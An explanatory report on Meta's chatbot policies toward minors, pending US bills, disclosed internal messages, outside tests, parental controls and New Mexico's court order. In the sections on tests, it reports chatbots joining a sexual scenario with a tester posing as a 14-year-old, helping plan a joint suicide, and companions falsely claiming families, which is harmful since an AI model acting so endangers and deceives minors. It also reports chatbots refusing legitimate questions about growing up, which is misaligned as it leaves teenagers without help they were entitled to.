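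The bill would protect users' privacy in several ways. Companies could collect only the minimum data needed, would have to encrypt it in transit, and could not sell or share it. They could hire outside firms to do the checks, but not firms closely tied to countries such as China or Russia. The limit on how long companies may keep the data is weak. They could hold it for as long as is reasonably necessary to "maintain compliance", and since the bill also requires them to re-verify users periodically, a company could cite that duty as a reason to keep records for years.

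Whether the bill survives a free speech challenge probably depends on which part a court examines. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites, which supports the provisions on sexual material. But in 2011 it struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, and the companion ban looks more like that law because it applies even when a chatbot says nothing sexual or dangerous. Supporters can reply that a simulated relationship is a product feature, not a work of expression. Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. The drafters seem to have expected a challenge. They declared the protection of children a "compelling governmental interest", the phrase courts use in their strictest test for speech restrictions, and the amended bill includes a clause that preserves the rest if a court strikes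 down one part.

Ambrose is also concerned that the nearly 100 state chatbot bills introduced so far could leave companies facing different rules in different states. The GUARD Act would not remove that problem, because it leaves in place any state law that protects users at least as well as it does. Its supporters see this as an advantage, since Congress would set a minimum and states could go further.

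The committee formally sent the bill to the full Senate on 11 May 2026. It has been available for a vote since then, but the Senate does not appear to have held one as of early December.

### KOSA and the House bill

KOSA has also stalled after winning wide support. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it unanimously on 5 August 2026, and Marsha Blackburn told colleagues that 75 senators backed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026). The same day, the committee advanced two chatbot measures by senators who had written to Meta a year earlier. The committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* lists them as Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act and the CHATBOT Act, which Schatz amended with Ted Cruz and John Curtis.

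The House had passed its own package, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117 at the end of June. Stanciuc's *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (2026) reports that the package leaves out KOSA's duty of care, which would require platforms to prevent certain harms to minors. MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026) reports that Blumenthal had already called the House text "dead in the Senate".

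Shortly before the October recess, Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass KOSA by unanimous consent, and Rand Paul objected. One senator can block such a request, but 75 supporters would be more than enough to pass the bill in an ordinary vote if Senate leaders scheduled one. The disagreement with the House would remain. Members of both chambers treat the duty of care as a red line, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026). Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its term ends, will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

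## What Meta changed, and what tests and court records show

Congress has not enacted any of these bills, so Meta has mostly decided for itself how its chatbots should treat minors. It first deleted the passages on romance, before the Reuters story ran. Andy Stone said at the time that the company was still revising GenAI: Content Risk Standards and that romantic conversations with children should never have been allowed. According to Global News, he also said Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had flagged. Reuters did not list them, but its story also covered rules on race, false information and violent images.

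Deleting a permission doesn't create a ban, and contractors who grade sample replies need a rule that marks a love scene with a teenager as unacceptable. Stone pointed to existing policies against content that sexualises children and against "sexualized role play between adults and minors". That wording leaves it unclear whether a chatbot could still flirt with a 15-year-old without mentioning sex. The unreleased revision would probably make this clear.

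### Whether the permission was a mistake

Stone told The Hill that the examples and notes came from teams working through hypothetical cases. That could be true of the examples involving the eight-year-old and the high-school pupil. Staff might even have added them after Meta's legal, policy and engineering departments approved the main text, in which case the approvals would be little evidence that those departments accepted the examples.

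But Reuters also quoted general rules, including one that let chatbots describe a child's attractiveness. That rule would allow such descriptions even without the example attached to it. Several departments could more easily have overlooked a badly chosen example in a document of more than 200 pages than approved a general rule by accident.

Internal messages from 2024 are also evidence against a drafting mistake. Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, sued Meta in 2023 over sexual material and propositions that reached children on Facebook and Instagram. According to Aaj TV's *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says*, his office obtained the messages through discovery, when each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant records. The messages became public on 26 January 2026. Reuters reported the next day that Mark Zuckerberg had approved minors' access to AI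 companions despite safety staff's warnings that the companions were capable of sexual interactions.

In March 2024 two employees discussed the "Romance AI chatbots" that staff were developing for users including minors. One wrote that colleagues had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", but that the generative AI group's leaders had resisted, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* quotes part of the exchange.

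Storyboard18 reports that, according to an internal summary from the previous month, Zuckerberg thought AI companions should be less restricted than the safety teams proposed. He reportedly favoured a framework of "choice and non-censorship" that would still block sexually explicit conversations for younger teenagers. Antigone Davis, Meta's head of global safety, supported stopping adults from creating romantic companions that were under 18, because she thought such companions sexualised minors. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, thought the company's approach was unwise and worried that sexual interactions could become teenagers' main use of the companions.

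The limit in that summary resembles the one in the leaked standards, which allowed romance but ruled out explicit description. If Meta was developing romantic chatbots that teenagers could use, a rule permitting romantic talk with them looks like a product decision. The resemblance doesn't prove this, because nobody has published the date of the standards and the reported messages don't mention the passages that Reuters saw.

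Stone called the state's account inaccurate and selective, according to IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots Online*. He said that even the documents New Mexico picked showed Zuckerberg telling staff to keep explicit AIs away from younger users and to stop adults from creating under-18 AIs for romance. He has a point about the evidence, because Zuckerberg wrote none of the disclosed messages. The state relies on colleagues' accounts of his decisions, and its lawyers chose which messages to file. But neither instruction Stone cited would prevent a chatbot from having a romantic but not sexually explicit conversation with a teenager, which the leaked rules allowed.

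The messages record plans and arguments among staff, but the best public evidence of what Meta's chatbots wrote to young users comes from adults who posed as teenagers.

### Tests before the August changes

In April 2025, Jeff Horwitz, who later broke the story of the leaked rules at Reuters, reported in the Wall Street Journal on the newspaper's tests of Meta's chatbots. Over several months, its testers held hundreds of conversations with Meta AI and AI characters while posing as users of different ages. In one, a chatbot with the licensed voice of wrestler and actor John Cena took part in a graphic sexual scenario with a tester posing as a 14-year-old girl.

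Meta dismissed the test as so manufactured that it was hypothetical. It estimated that sexual content made up 0.02% of the replies its chatbots gave to users under 18 over a 30-day period, or one reply in 5,000. The share of teenagers who received at least one such reply could be much higher, since a regular user might receive hundreds of replies in a month. The estimate also depends on what Meta counted as sexual, which may not have included a love scene that its own standards marked as acceptable. It may also have left out teenagers who had registered as adults.

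Meta's low figure and the Journal's findings can both be right. The Journal's testers were looking for failures, so they could show that the safeguards failed but not how often they failed in ordinary use. Meta could measure ordinary use because it holds the logs, but outsiders could not check its figure.

After the Journal shared its findings, Meta blocked accounts registered to minors from sexual roleplay with Meta AI and restricted explicit conversations in celebrities' voices. It kept a written rule allowing its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children until Reuters asked about it in August.

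Common Sense Media published its risk assessment of Meta AI and the companion versions on 28 August 2025. Its testers found that the chatbot would help a teenager plan a joint suicide, illegal drug use or a cyberbullying campaign. It engaged with sexual content but often refused to answer legitimate questions about friendship and growing up. Some companions claimed to have families, or to have seen the teenager "in the hallway". The testers also found that the chatbot's memory feature kept bringing up dangerous details from earlier conversations, such as extreme weight-loss goals.

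These findings suggest that Meta had more to fix than one bad rule on romance. They also show that simply blocking more topics is a poor remedy, because it can make a chatbot less helpful to teenagers without making it safer. But the announcement of the assessment doesn't include the number of conversations or a failure rate, so nobody can use the assessment as a baseline to measure how much Meta's later changes helped.

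### Limits on what teenagers can reach

Meta announced new limits within two days of that assessment. It said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or romance with teenagers, and to direct them to professional support instead. It also limited teenagers to characters focused on education and creativity, blocking access to others such as "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl". The Decoder's *Meta updates its chatbots to block sensitive and romantic conversations with teens* (2025) reports that Meta spokeswoman Stephanie Otway called these "interim changes" and admitted that the previous guidelines had been inadequate. Her admission is hard to reconcile with Stone's account that the policies were sound and only some examples contradicted them.

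The restriction on characters is more dependable than the training. Training only makes a romantic reply less likely, so a persistent user may still get one, but a teenager can't get any reply from a character they can't open. Neither limit protected adults such as Thongbue Wongbandue, and Meta did not publish the instructions it gave its trainers.

On 17 October 2025, Instagram head Adam Mosseri and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, announced parental controls for early the next year in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025). Parents would be able to turn off one-on-one chats with AI characters, block individual characters and see what topics their teenager discussed. If the employee's message from March 2024 is accurate, Meta had accepted an idea that Zuckerberg rejected 19 months earlier. But parents would not be able to turn off the general assistant (Associated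 Press, 2025), which Common Sense Media had just judged unsafe for anyone under 18.

Mosseri and Wang also described a standard inspired by film ratings, under which chatbots should not give teenagers replies that would feel out of place in a film for ages 13 and over. Meta later clarified that the Motion Picture Association, the industry body behind American film ratings, had neither helped with the settings nor endorsed them. The standard is little help with romance, because films for that age group often include love stories, while a chatbot can play the teenager's romantic partner. The more relevant safeguard was a separate rule that teenagers could use only characters focused on subjects such as education, sports and hobbies.

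On 23 January 2026, before the new controls for AI characters arrived, Meta announced that teenagers around the world would lose access to the characters, starting in the coming weeks, until a new version was ready. The pause would apply to anyone who had given a teenager's birthday and to people who said they were adults but whom Meta's age prediction technology flagged as likely teenagers. Mosseri and Wang give no error rate for that technology, so it is unclear how many teenagers with a false birth date still have access.

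This was Meta's strongest change and came close to what the coalition that included the Tech Oversight Project had demanded in May 2025. But the coalition wanted companions for minors removed permanently, and Meta described a temporary pause while it built something better. The announcement came three days before New Mexico's documents became public and about a week before the trial began. The timing suggests a connection, but Meta did not cite the case as a reason. Meta does not appear to have restored teenagers' access to the characters by early December 2026.

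### What supervising parents can see

Meta's later changes mostly concerned the assistant, which teenagers could still use. The company introduced lists of topics for parents in April (Meta, *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI*, 2026) and added warnings in July (Meta, *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress*, 2026). In October it extended supervision to the separate Meta AI app (Hutchinson, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, 2026).

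| Date in 2026 | What a supervising parent gets | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| April | Topics the teenager raised with Meta AI in the past seven days on Instagram, Facebook or Messenger | The messages and the replies |
| 16 July | An alert if a chat with Meta AI suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm | Romantic and sexual conversations |
| 5 October | A similar list of topics for the Meta AI app | The messages and the replies |

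All of this works only if a parent has set up supervision. Meta said in April that the number of supervised US teenagers had more than doubled in a year, but did not give the number. Fairplay objected that such tools make parents, instead of the platform, responsible for safety, according to Android Central's *Meta gives parents a way to see what their teens are asking*.

The lists also don't detect romantic talk well. Meta's example topics include school, entertainment, writing, and health and wellbeing, with subcategories such as fitness and mental health. A love scene could plausibly appear under "writing" or "entertainment", where few parents would notice it. The list shows at most ten topics at a time, and teenagers can see it too, according to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*. A topic appears even if Meta AI refused to answer, so a parent who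 sees a worrying one can't tell whether the safeguard worked. But leaving out the messages protects teenagers' privacy, which matters if they ask about something they can't discuss at home.

The July alerts are more specific. Software flags a chat, a person at Meta reviews it, and the company alerts the parent even if the teenager's intent is ambiguous. The alerts began in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and Meta promised to offer them worldwide by the end of the year. It was also building a way to contact emergency services when an adult or teenage user seemed at imminent risk of suicide. Meta could presumably detect and review romantic conversations in the same way, but it has not announced an alert for them.

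Meta also asked more than 75 mental health clinicians to review the assistant's responses to hundreds of prompts about suicide and self-harm. This is the most systematic check the company has described, and it could reveal replies that are technically safe but cold or abrupt. The announcement does not include the clinicians' scores, and the review did not cover romance.

In the same announcement, Meta gave its clearest public replacement for the deleted permission. It wrote that under the default setting for teenagers, the assistant "is trained not to engage in sexual or romantic conversations with teens". Parents can choose a stricter setting, called Limited Content, in which the assistant declines a broader range of prompts. This wording on the default setting rules out the romantic talk that the old standards allowed and drops their distinction between romance and explicit sex. But it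 describes what Meta trained the assistant to do, and the Journal had found chatbots doing things that Meta's rules already prohibited.

No outside group appears to have published a comparable test since these changes. A useful one would repeat the same conversations on accounts registered to 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds, and on accounts where a teenager had claimed to be an adult. The conversations would need to be long, because safeguards can weaken as a chat goes on, and the testers would need to report how many failed. Even a good result would not show how often real teenagers run into problems, which independent researchers could measure only if Meta let them examine a sample of its logs.

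### The New Mexico order and the national settlement

A court has tried to make Meta's promises about chatbots binding. The New Mexico case had two phases, according to New Mexico Courts' *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026): a jury trial in February and March 2026 under the state's consumer protection law, and a trial before a judge in May on whether Meta had created a public nuisance. The jury found 75,000 violations and imposed $375 million in penalties, or $5,000 for each. A separate case produced a verdict against Meta and YouTube that same month. The New Mexico jury considered how Meta ran Facebook and Instagram, so its verdict is not a finding that the chatbots harmed anyone.

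In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million. His decree, which The Jerusalem Post reports will last five years, also requires safeguards for AI chatbots. Torrez described them as "a direct ban on romantic and sexualized AI chatbot interactions with minors", according to Gioino (2026), in *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*. Meta had already announced a similar restriction, which it could drop at any time, but it would need the court's permission to drop the safeguards in the decree.

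The order has not yet tested that. It protects only children in New Mexico and sets no deadline for Meta to introduce the measures, and Meta has said it will appeal, PBS reports. Torrez was also drafting state legislation on AI chatbots that month, which suggests he did not think the court case would be enough.

The much larger settlement that Meta reached with 51 attorneys general on 26 August 2026 does not appear to cover chatbots. It resolved a 2023 lawsuit over addictive features on Facebook and Instagram. The terms listed in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) include a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, a block on overnight use and a ban on showing them like counts, but do not mention AI characters or Meta AI. Torrez, whose state was not part of the deal, complained that it lacked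 New Mexico's ban on romantic chats.

The settlement could still affect the chatbots indirectly. Meta must do more to detect users under 18, and all restrictions on teenagers' chats depend on knowing which users are teenagers. It also must not make false or misleading statements about its safety features. If Meta claimed that its assistant refused romantic talk with teenagers while knowing that it often didn't, the states might argue that Meta had broken this term, but a court would have to decide whether the term covers AI. A federal judge approved the settlement the day Meta and the states announced it, giving the company six months to make the product changes, according to PPC Land (2026). An independent auditor will check that Meta complies, but may have no reason to examine what the chatbots write to teenagers, because the published terms contain no rule on chatbots.
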